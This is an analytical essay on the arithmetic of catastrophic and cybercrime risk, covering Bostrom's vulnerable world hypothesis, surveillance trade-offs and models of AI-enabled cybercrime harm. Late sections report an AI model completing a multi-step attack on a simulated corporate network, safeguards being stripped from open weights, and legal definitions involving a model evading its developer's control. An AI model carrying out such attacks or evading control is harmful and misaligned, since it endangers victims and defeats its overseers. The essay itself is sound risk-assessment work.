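The benefit of such defences over a long period depends on whether they fail independently for each attack or for all attacks together. If a defence has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attack that would otherwise have ended civilisation, it has the same effect as a tenfold cut in the number of those attacks, and the 1,000-year risk is still 83%. If there is instead a 90% chance that it stops every attack and a 10% chance that it stops none, the 1,000-year risk is only 10%. The average attack is equally likely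 to fail in both cases, but in the first case each attack is another chance for the defence to fail. Real defences would fall between the two, because attackers learn from one another's failures and would have centuries to look for a weakness.

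## Bostrom's "easy nukes" and the number of people willing to use them

In Sotos's model, a single success ends civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also considered weapons that would devastate civilisation only if hundreds of people used them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which powers both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

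Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, spreading the knowledge further. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the students and professors it expelled would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. One leak would have been enough to reveal the secret, and with so many people able to leak it, somebody almost certainly would have.

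Some of the people who learned the secret would have destroyed cities. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments ban glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having the materials. In his pessimistic scenario, societies break up and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

The main obstacle to building a real nuclear bomb is the nuclear material, not the cost of the energy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

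Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If it does, continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

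### How many attacks it takes

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusions or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group.

If bombs were that easy to make, nearly everybody would be a capable actor, so it is simpler to let N count only the people who are both able and willing to attack. p is then each such person's chance of success. The expected number of successes, λ, is the same either way. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were willing, N would be 8,000.

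Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. The first condition now means about 1.2 billion deaths. Destroying 200 cities would be enough if an average of six million people died in each. If every willing person destroys a different city, 8,000 of them are far more than enough. A tenfold cut leaves 800, still four times as many as needed. A hundredfold cut leaves 80, too few to reach 1.2 billion deaths, although they would still kill about 480 million people, several times as many as died in both world wars.

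Let k be the number of successes needed. When p is small, the chance of exactly j successes is about e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!, where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. Adding this up for every j from 0 to k − 1 gives the chance that there are too few successes, so

chance of at least k successes ≈ 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

With k = 1, the probability is 1 − e^(−λ). With a large k, it rises much more abruptly as λ grows, because random variation is small relative to the total. At k = 200, it goes from about 1% to 99% as λ rises from 170 to 235. At k = 1, the same change requires λ to grow about 460-fold, from 0.01 to 4.6.

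When k is large, a tenfold cut therefore removes nearly all of the risk if λ starts between k and ten times k, and has almost no effect otherwise. In the example, λ is 8,000 because every willing person succeeds. If each had only a 10% chance, they would destroy about 800 cities, and a tenfold cut would prevent devastation by reducing that to about 80. If each had a 1% chance, they would destroy only about 80 cities, and civilisation would survive without any cut.

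An attack's destructiveness can matter as much as its difficulty. Bostrom imagines a "moderately easy" bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and yields only a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world. But if the same five people could spend the year making a disease that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years. If λ were 5 in both cases, the chance of at least one success would be 99.3%, but the chance of 200 successes would be practically zero.

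Bostrom argues that the existence of hundreds of willing bombers "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, provided that any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of being one. The law makes the number of willing people predictable only if their share of the population is known. Righetti's estimates for biological attacks show how much the number of attempts depends on that share. The estimate for people without scientific training was 0.01 attempts a year per million capable people. At that rate, 8 billion people would make 80 attempts a year, and 200 cities would be destroyed in two and a half years if every attempt succeeded. Righetti's lowest estimate for science graduates, based on the number of people with extreme beliefs, was 500 times smaller. At that rate, there would be one attempt every six years, and 200 attempts would take more than a thousand years.

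### Halving the number of willing people

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people who want to cause such a disaster would do much to prevent it. He suggests that halving that number would more plausibly lower the risk by 5% or 10% than by half. Bostrom and van der Merwe go further in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), saying that the risk would fall significantly only if almost no such people remained.

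Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. Bostrom supposes that a new technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. The technology might then be about equally likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. This is roughly a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale.

Bostrom doesn't show how this leads to 5% or 10%, but the calculation is short. Suppose that every willing person succeeds, and that k is uniform on a logarithmic scale over K orders of magnitude, from 1 to 10^K. Devastation happens whenever k is no larger than N, so for N within that range

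risk = log₁₀(N)/K.

Halving N lowers its base-10 logarithm by about 0.3, so the risk falls by about 0.3/K, where K is the uncertainty in orders of magnitude. A tenfold cut lowers the logarithm by 1, so the risk falls by 1/K. If K is 6, halving N lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and a tenfold cut lowers it by 17. If K is 3, the reductions are 10 and 33 points. Bostrom's range therefore fits uncertainty of between three and six orders of magnitude.

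These percentage points equal the share of the risk removed only when N is at the top of the range, where the risk starts at 100%. For smaller N, halving N removes 0.3/log₁₀(N) of the risk, and cutting it tenfold removes 1/log₁₀(N). With 8,000 willing people and a K of 4 or more, halving removes about 8% of the risk and a tenfold cut removes about 26%.

Bostrom's five equally likely weapons give a similar result. The table shows which of them would kill 1.2 billion people if every willing person succeeds and their victims don't overlap.

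| Deaths each attacker can cause | Attackers needed | 8,000 willing | 800 willing | 80 willing | 8 willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10 million | 120 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 100 million | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 billion | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everybody | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Chance of devastation** | | **100%** | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** |

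Each tenfold cut in the number of willing people lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. Halving the number from 160 to 80 also lowers it by 20 points, but halving from 8,000 to 4,000 doesn't change it, because 4,000 people are enough with any of the five weapons. Averaged over all starting numbers within a power of ten, halving lowers the chance by about 6 points.

The table supports Bostrom's claim about halving, but the stronger claim in the later essay is exaggerated. Stopping 90% of willing people cuts the risk by a fifth, even though it is far from stopping them all.

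The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. Weapons that let one person kill everybody may be much rarer than weapons that let one person kill a million. If each tenfold increase in killing power made a weapon ten times less likely, the weakest of the five would account for 90% of the risk, and cutting the number of willing people from 8,000 to 800 would remove that 90%. Bostrom says only that we should "arguably" use the uniform distribution, and there is no record of such weapons to test it against.

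Uncertainty about p would spread the risk over more powers of ten, as it did in Sotos's model, making each cut in the number of willing people less valuable. Better knowledge of k would have the opposite effect. If k were known to be 200, halving the number of willing people from 300 to 150 would prevent nearly all of the risk, while halving it from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent none.

### Small groups that employers can screen

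Bostrom makes an exception for technologies that only a few people can use at first, such as biologists in a particular kind of laboratory. Suppose 5,000 people work in such laboratories, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to use the technology to destroy civilisation. The expected number of willing people is 0.005, so the chance that there is at least one is about 0.5%. Screening that keeps out nine in ten willing people would lower this to 0.05%. The logarithmic argument does not apply here, because the uncertainty is mainly about whether there is anybody to stop. A tenfold cut therefore removes almost 90% of the risk, even if one attacker is enough.

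Screening would help only until the technology became easy enough for other people to use, which might take a few years. Bostrom also points out that countries don't coordinate their existing checks on laboratory staff, so a would-be attacker can look for a job where the rules are looser. The checks also focus on access to dangerous organisms, although information and equipment increasingly matter more.

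The same reasoning applies to governments. Bostrom describes a "safe first strike", in which a country could destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could respond. Very few countries would have this ability, so the risk would be low if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of using it. But fear that the other side might strike first could make each of them quite likely to attack. With N so small and p so large, making even a few governments more peaceful would lower the risk considerably. Bostrom thinks this would be difficult, but less difficult than changing the minds of nearly everybody in the apocalyptic residual.

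### When attacks affect later attacks

The calculations so far treat the attackers as independent, but Bostrom expects one nuclear attack to make others more likely, because everybody would then know that such an attack was possible. The following calculations are not Bostrom's, and their inputs are invented for illustration.

Suppose each attack inspires half an attack on average. Ten people who would have attacked anyway then lead to 20 attacks in total, and cutting their number tenfold still cuts the total tenfold. If each attack instead inspires two more on average, the attacks can multiply until nobody willing is left. When the number of imitators varies at random, a chain that starts from one attack has about an 80% chance of growing this way. With ten initial attacks the chance is nearly 100%, so arresting nine of the ten original attackers lowers it only to about 80%.

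A cut that also removes nine in ten potential imitators works much better. On average, each attack would then inspire only 0.2 others, and one initial attack would lead to 1.25 attacks in total. Imitation therefore makes it more valuable to reduce the number of people who might ever want to attack, not just the number already planning to.

Failed attacks can have the opposite effect, because one of them may trigger an effective crackdown that prevents all later attempts, as in the *Safety Cases* example. Suppose that people make attempts one after another and that one success is enough. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance c of failing in a way that triggers such a crackdown, then with plenty of attackers

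overall probability ≈ s/(s + c).

With s = 0.05 and c = 0.5, this ceiling is about 9.1%. The exact probability for N attempts is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s − c)^N. This gives 9.1% for both 100 and 10 potential attackers, so a tenfold cut in their number hardly changes the probability. If the attempts were independent, the same cut would lower it from 99% to 40%. Halving each attempt's chance of success would lower the ceiling to about 5%.

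The ceiling is higher if attackers don't wait for one another. If ten people attempt an attack at the same time, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds before any crackdown can begin. Cutting the number of attackers tenfold would help in that case, because it would leave one person trying at a time and lower the probability to about 9%. Crackdowns may also lapse. If every crackdown ended after ten years and attempts resumed, the probability of at least one success over ten rounds would be about 61%.

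When many successes are needed, the early ones also give governments a reason to act. Suppose cities are destroyed one at a time, and each loss has a 5% chance of leading to an effective crackdown. The chance of losing 200 cities before a crackdown is 0.95^199, or about one in 27,000, however many people are willing to attack. At 1% per city, it would be about 14%. If a weapon could kill billions in a single attack, governments would have no earlier losses to respond to.

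These figures make easy nuclear bombs look less dangerous than Bostrom suggests, but they depend on finding a crackdown that works. They also leave out the economic damage the crackdown would do. A society that had to give up glass and electricity would probably lose more than half of its output for over a decade, which would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation even without the loss of 200 cities.

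### How reliable policing would have to be

Bostrom concludes that the only general protection against weapons of this kind is the ability to stop almost anybody who starts preparing an attack. One example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output in total.

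Catching 90% of attackers reduces the number of successful attacks as much as persuading 90% of them to give up. Bostrom's argument against trying to reduce the number of people willing to attack therefore applies equally to mediocre policing. The case for policing depends on it being more reliable than persuasion could be.

How reliable policing must be depends on k, the number of successful attacks that devastation takes. If 8,000 people are willing and k is 200, police must stop about 97.9% of attackers to lower the risk to 1%. If one success is enough, they can miss only about one in 800,000. Bostrom and van der Merwe accept this, writing that with a sufficiently destructive weapon even one person who evades surveillance would be too many.

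The need for international cooperation varies in the same way. A country with 1% of the world's population would have about 80 willing people. Even if it refused to monitor anybody, those 80 people could not destroy 200 cities by themselves, although attackers from elsewhere might move there. If one success were enough, a single country that refused to monitor anybody would make everybody else's surveillance nearly useless. This is why Bostrom thinks some technologies would require strong global governance as well as policing.

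Surveillance on this scale would also affect innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one in 10,000 people worldwide. To keep the number that low, the authorities would need a method that cleared 9,999 out of 10,000 innocent people and still caught nearly every plotter. Bostrom mentions milder options, such as denying suspects the necessary materials or making only people of particular concern wear tags. These would reduce the harm from each mistake but would not make plotters easier to identify.

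Governments could not build such a system quickly, and somebody might publish the recipe for a weapon with only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. But a future government could abuse it, and he leaves open whether the protection is worth that risk.

### Making fewer people want to attack

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up too early on reducing the residual. Its membership is not fixed, and Ćirković argues that totalitarianism drives a significant fraction of its members to extremism. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

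Ćirković recommends opposing totalitarian movements and helping people leave extremism. Some people would still be willing to use easy nukes, but these measures could delay an attack. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones, which would help no matter how many people are willing to use them.

The novel illustrates both the appeal of this approach and the problem with it. One person's message is enough to bring the invasion, so preventing most people like Ye from becoming extremists would not have helped much. Her main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism, so even the end of totalitarianism would have left somebody willing. Ćirković does not estimate how many real extremists owe their views to totalitarian rule.

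Ćirković's proposal looks better in combination with policing. With 8,000 willing people, police who stop 90% of attackers would let 800 through, which is enough to destroy 200 cities. Reducing the number of willing people tenfold would also leave 800. If governments did both, and the police still stopped 90%, only 80 would succeed. The combination is valuable even if one success is enough, provided that the police are very good. If they would let through an average of only 0.1 attackers a century, halving the number of willing people would almost halve the remaining risk.

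Ćirković also warns that surveillance could become oppressive enough to create new extremists. The logarithmic calculation suggests that these extremists would add less risk than one might expect. If halving the residual removes only 5 to 10 percentage points of risk, doubling it adds no more than that. Policing that stops 90% of attackers would have to increase the residual tenfold to cancel its own benefit. But if policing is nearly perfect and the weapon needs only one success, doubling the residual would almost double the risk, so Ćirković's warning is most relevant to the system that Bostrom describes.

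Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, asks whether governments could avoid this problem by designing surveillance that protects people's freedom as well as their safety. Nielsen's example is encryption that lets companies check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without seeing what the customer has ordered. Such methods might prevent much of the resentment that worries Ćirković, but Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system on these principles.

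Ćirković adds that even an easy weapon probably requires a minimum number of people working together. If so, reducing the number of willing people could help far more than Bostrom allows. Cutting that number from 8,000 to 800 reduces the possible pairs a hundredfold, from about 32 million to about 320,000, and the possible five-person teams about 100,000-fold. If willing people met only by chance, the number of actual teams would fall by similar factors. The real effect would be smaller because willing people can look for one another online, and a charismatic leader can recruit people who would never have attacked alone. This does not apply to Bostrom's easy bomb, since hundreds of people could each destroy a city alone.

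### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making small groups more destructive. Many people say it is, but Hanson had not seen any of them support the claim with data. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared the deadliness of weapons through history. The most powerful weapons had become far deadlier, but a nuclear bomb was about as deadly per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

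Hanson's doubt concerns k, because the number of attackers needed falls as each one becomes more destructive. Killing the 1.2 billion people that Bostrom's definition requires would take about 440,000 attacks as deadly as the one on New York in 2001. If 8,000 people each carried out one such attack, they would kill 22 million, less than 2% of that total. Attacks would have to be about 55 times deadlier for 8,000 to be enough. If Kelly and Sandberg are right, attacks are not moving steadily towards that level.

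But Bostrom fears a sudden discovery, which nobody could predict from a trend. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anybody who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole landscape alight. Historical data would show no trend until somebody understood the chemistry. Nielsen has not worked out the details, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it. Hanson's argument is therefore better evidence against a gradual increase in danger than against an abrupt one.

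Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, since we can imagine equally extreme cases in which stronger government causes the disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a weapon like Bostrom's appears this century, and that it would certainly devastate civilisation without nearly perfect policing. Such policing would lower the risk of devastation by at most ten percentage points. If it raised the chance of an equally harmful worldwide dictatorship by more than ten points, it would do more harm than good. Bostrom agrees that the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is likely. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance because they are well known. Hanson replies that we should look for unfamiliar disadvantages as carefully as Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits.

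### Protecting the surroundings

Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is. The answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 nobody could have wiped out humanity. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, but only by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks biological engineering has now made world-changing destruction plausible for smaller groups at much lower cost.

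The arithmetic supports treating vulnerability as a matter of degree. If we knew N, p and a large k exactly, the risk would usually be close to either 0% or 100%. Since we know none of them well, a tenfold change in any one shifts our estimate of the risk by a moderate amount.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) to speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power it would give people and the lower barriers to making such technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. Such discoveries could raise the number of capable attackers (N) and lower the number needed (k) at the same time. If ten times as many people could attack and each attack did ten times as much damage, N/k would rise a hundredfold.

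Nielsen uses fire safety as a model for a response. Almost anybody can buy matches, and nobody tries to make matches that can't start a harmful fire. Societies instead use fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. These measures leave N at nearly the whole population. They lower p by making each fire less likely to spread, and raise k by limiting the damage from fires that do spread.

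If similar protection reduced the deaths from each attack tenfold, it would take 2,000 attacks instead of 200 to devastate civilisation. This would have the same effect on the chance of devastation as a tenfold cut in the number of willing people. The protection would also save lives if there were too few attacks to devastate civilisation. For example, 80 attacks would kill about 48 million people instead of 480 million.

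Protection is slow to build, though, and Nielsen notes that it usually depends on institutions, which change more slowly than technology. Nielsen suggests that societies might be able to secure their buildings against airborne diseases if biological disasters became common enough, but Bostrom thinks it may be impossible to protect against nuclear explosions. In that case, people would have to prevent attacks or hope that bombs remain hard to make.

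## Cyberattacks, where some attackers always succeed

Unlike Bostrom's easy nuclear bombs, which are imaginary, cybercrime already succeeds all the time. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, about 256,000 of which involved a loss of money. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

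Here N is the number of attempted attacks, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one attack succeeds can't guide policy here, because it would still be practically 100% if successful attacks fell ten-thousandfold, from 256,000 a year to about 26, sparing nearly all the victims. The harm from cybercrime adds up across attacks, so the useful measure is the expected number of successes multiplied by the harm each one does.

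### What a tenfold cut would save

Estimates of the total cost range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 of them, then built their own from a British government survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for spending on cybersecurity. They put losses to individuals at about $200 billion a year, losses and clean-up costs for businesses at another $200 billion, and additional spending on protection at $100 billion.

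Estimates of worldwide losses depend heavily on guesses about unreported crime. In 2024, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI. If that is a tenth of actual American losses, and losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of each economy, the worldwide total is 16.6 × 10 × 3.8, or about $630 billion. If victims report nine tenths of their losses, the total is only about $70 billion.

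A fifth of the $500 billion is spending on protection, which businesses would not cancel as soon as attacks became rarer. If the rest is proportional to the number of attacks, a tenfold cut in attacks would save $360 billion a year, or 72% of the total. The saving would be $450 billion if protection spending fell in proportion too. Businesses might later spend less on protection, but that could raise p for the attackers who remained.

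### How much harm AI could add

Anterola and colleagues start their model of AI-enabled cybercrime from the $500 billion, which they divide among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they calculate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. The table shows five of the ten, with the harm AI would add if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

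| Kind of attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Yearly harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account theft through phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Attacks through a shared supplier | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35 billion | $0.2 billion |
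| National-scale attacks | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12 billion | $0.002 billion |
| **All ten kinds** | **103 million** | | | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To calculate the last column, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds some attempts with their own chance of success. For phishing, they assume 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed. That gives 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. About 73% of the total comes from common, fairly unskilled attacks. AI adds almost nothing at the bottom of the table because Anterola and colleagues assume that newcomers nearly always fail at the hardest attacks.

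They then multiply the added harm by a number that depends on who can use the model. The number is 1 for public access through the company's own servers.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody, with a copy of the model's weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anybody, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anybody, with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
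| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | about 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Vetting has a range of multipliers because it stops some attackers better than others. Anterola and colleagues assume that it would remove 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers but only 91% from state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. On these assumptions, restricting a model to vetted customers reduces the added harm about 200-fold. A tenfold cut in attempts would reduce it far less, leaving $6.8 billion.

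### Which numbers are assumptions

Only the $500 billion total comes from an outside estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to that total, and they cite no source for the multipliers. Open weights double the harm in the model because Anterola and colleagues set that multiplier at 2. The model can be used to calculate how much harm vetting would have to prevent, but not whether any company's vetting prevents that much. For example, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, vetting would have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm from public access.

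The authors' strongest claim is that unrestricted public access adds at least $13.6 billion a year in harm, for any cost of cybercrime within the 90% range. But at the low end of that range, the added harm would fall below $1 billion if AI added less than about a fourteenth as many attempts as they assume.

The paper uses a 60% success rate for AI-enabled attacks on large firms because Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six out of ten tries. It also gives a lower rate of 8.4%, calculated by multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage of such an attack. With that rate, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

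A larger problem is that the model applies the higher success rates only to the attempts that AI adds. Existing criminals could use the same tools. If their success rates rose to the same levels for the six kinds of attack that AI helps with in the model, they would do another $96.5 billion of harm, bringing the total to about $164 billion.

The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defences removed three quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would be about $31 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI might reduce cybercrime overall, though nobody has measured the net effect.

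### When the remaining attackers make up the difference

A tenfold cut in attempts removes 90% of additive harm by definition, but a tenfold cut in the number of attackers may remove much less. Suppose a hundred criminal groups each make 1,000 attacks a year, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Together the groups do $100 million of harm a year. The table shows what happens if the police shut down ninety of them.

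| Situation | Harm with 100 groups | Harm with 10 groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups are equal and nothing else changes | $100 million | $10 million | 90% |
| The remaining groups automate and make five times as many attacks | $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
| Five groups do 80% of the harm, and the police miss all five | $100 million | $81 million | 19% |
| Only 2,000 firms are worth attacking, and each can lose $10,000 once a year | $20 million | $8 million | 60% |

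Automation matters most if labour limits how many attacks a group can make. If each remaining group made ten times as many attacks, together they would do as much harm as all hundred did before. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people use it, which would make their estimates too low. Some laboratory evidence suggests this could happen. University of Toronto researchers built a prototype program that spread across a test network without human help, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026).

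When groups differ in size, cutting their number by a given percentage can reduce harm by a smaller or larger percentage. If the police caught the five largest of 100 groups and 85 of the others, they would cut the number of groups by 90% and the harm by 98%. Members of the closed groups might also join the remaining ones, in which case arresting leaders would reduce the number of groups by more than it reduced the number of criminals.

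When targets are scarce, attackers often hit the same ones. The hundred groups make 10,000 attacks that would succeed, an average of five per firm, so only e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the firms escape. With ten groups the average is 0.5, and 61% escape. These figures come from applying the formula for at least one success to each firm separately. Harm that seems to add up across the whole economy can therefore already be near its maximum for each firm, and the police would barely reduce it by shutting down the first few groups.

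### What crime records show

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). The 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency made up 18% of the total but 54% of the losses, averaging about $63,000 each, compared with $11,500 for the rest. Because losses vary so much between crimes, preventing a tenth of the reported crimes could save anything from almost nothing to several billion dollars, depending on which ones were prevented.

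These figures group losses by type of crime, not by who committed it, so we can't tell from them whether a few large groups or thousands of small ones run most cryptocurrency scams. We would need to know that to predict the effect of removing attackers.

The FBI also counted complaints related to AI for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of almost $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Complaints of all kinds rose by about 149,000 from the year before, so AI-related crimes would account for only 15% of the rise even if none of them would have happened without AI.

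The true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write a message or choose a target, but the records are too poor to show how much higher. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could directly detect a gradual AI-driven increase from the available data. Anterola and colleagues model an extra $67.9 billion a year, which would raise the worldwide total by 14%, while the 90% range for that total spans a factor of ten.

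### Where to draw the line for a catastrophe

Governments may care more about a few disastrous attacks than about the yearly total. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the safety of the most capable AI models, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires that the model either carried it out with no meaningful human oversight or evaded the control of its developer or user. An attack by an ordinary criminal who only used AI for advice would not meet either condition.

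Most attacks cost far less than $1 billion. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. The full cost of an attack is usually more than the ransom, but each of these payments would have to be at least fifty times larger to reach $1 billion.

The same attackers can be saturated at one threshold but not at another. The next table uses Anterola and colleagues' figures for attacks without the harm AI adds, and treats every success of a given kind as equally harmful.

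| Cost of a single attack | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Chance after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 10 million | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| At least $500 million | 77 | practically 100% | 99.97% |
| More than $1 billion | 7.2 | 99.95% | 53% |
| At least $10 billion | 1.2 | 72% | 12% |

A tenfold cut in the number of capable attackers prevents the same share of the harm in every row, but it hardly changes the chance of an attack above $500 million, while it removes most of the chance of one above $10 billion. A government that aims to prevent any attack above a set threshold would therefore see almost no value in the cut if the threshold were $500 million, but a lot if it were $10 billion.

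The choice between a yearly total and a single incident matters even more for the harm that AI adds. Anterola and colleagues put that harm at $67.9 billion a year and compare it with SB 53's $1 billion benchmark, though they warn that the benchmark applies to a single incident. In their model, the attempts that AI adds would produce only 0.0026 attacks a year costing more than $1 billion, so the chance of at least one such attack in a given year is about 0.3%.

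The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks as a risk that developers must assess. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include AI-enabled growth in the number of smaller attacks. An increase of 0.2% on a baseline of $500 billion would add $1 billion.

### How often attacks have crossed the line

The model's estimate of seven attacks a year above $1 billion can't be right. At that rate, there would have been about 120 between 2009 and 2025. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) looked at worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) that destroy or lock data. They found two that had caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, both in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and think these were plausibly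 the most damaging cyberattacks ever.

This error need not affect the total, because Anterola and colleagues could assign the same $500 billion to smaller attacks. We can therefore learn very little about the chance of a catastrophe from an estimate of total harm. Assigning a fixed cost to each kind of attack can also hide disasters, since attack sizes may be heavy-tailed, as they are for terrorism. If one in 100,000 of the model's 37,500 successful ransomware and data-theft attacks on large firms cost over $1 billion, there would be a 31% chance of at least one such attack a year.

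Halstead and Righetti put the past rate of billion-dollar worms at about 13% a year. They also asked eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters how likely a $10 billion worm would be in 2026 if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could do the hardest part of the work using AI that anybody could download without safeguards. The median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%, about three times what each group expected without the improvement in AI.

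| Worm attack | Chance in one year | After a tenfold cut | Chance in ten years | After a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 billion, at the past rate | 13% | 1.4% | 75% | 13% |
| At least $10 billion, with AI help, superforecasters | 15% | 1.6% | 80% | 15% |
| At least $10 billion, with AI help, experts | 41% | 5% | 99.5% | 41% |

The cut here divides the expected number of successful worms by ten. This removes close to 90% of the one-year risk in every row, even though ordinary cybercrime succeeds millions of times a year. The experts' ten-year figure is already close to 100% before the cut. But the ten-year columns assume that the rate stays constant, which Halstead and Righetti doubt. A first attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators, so their model covers only the first attack.

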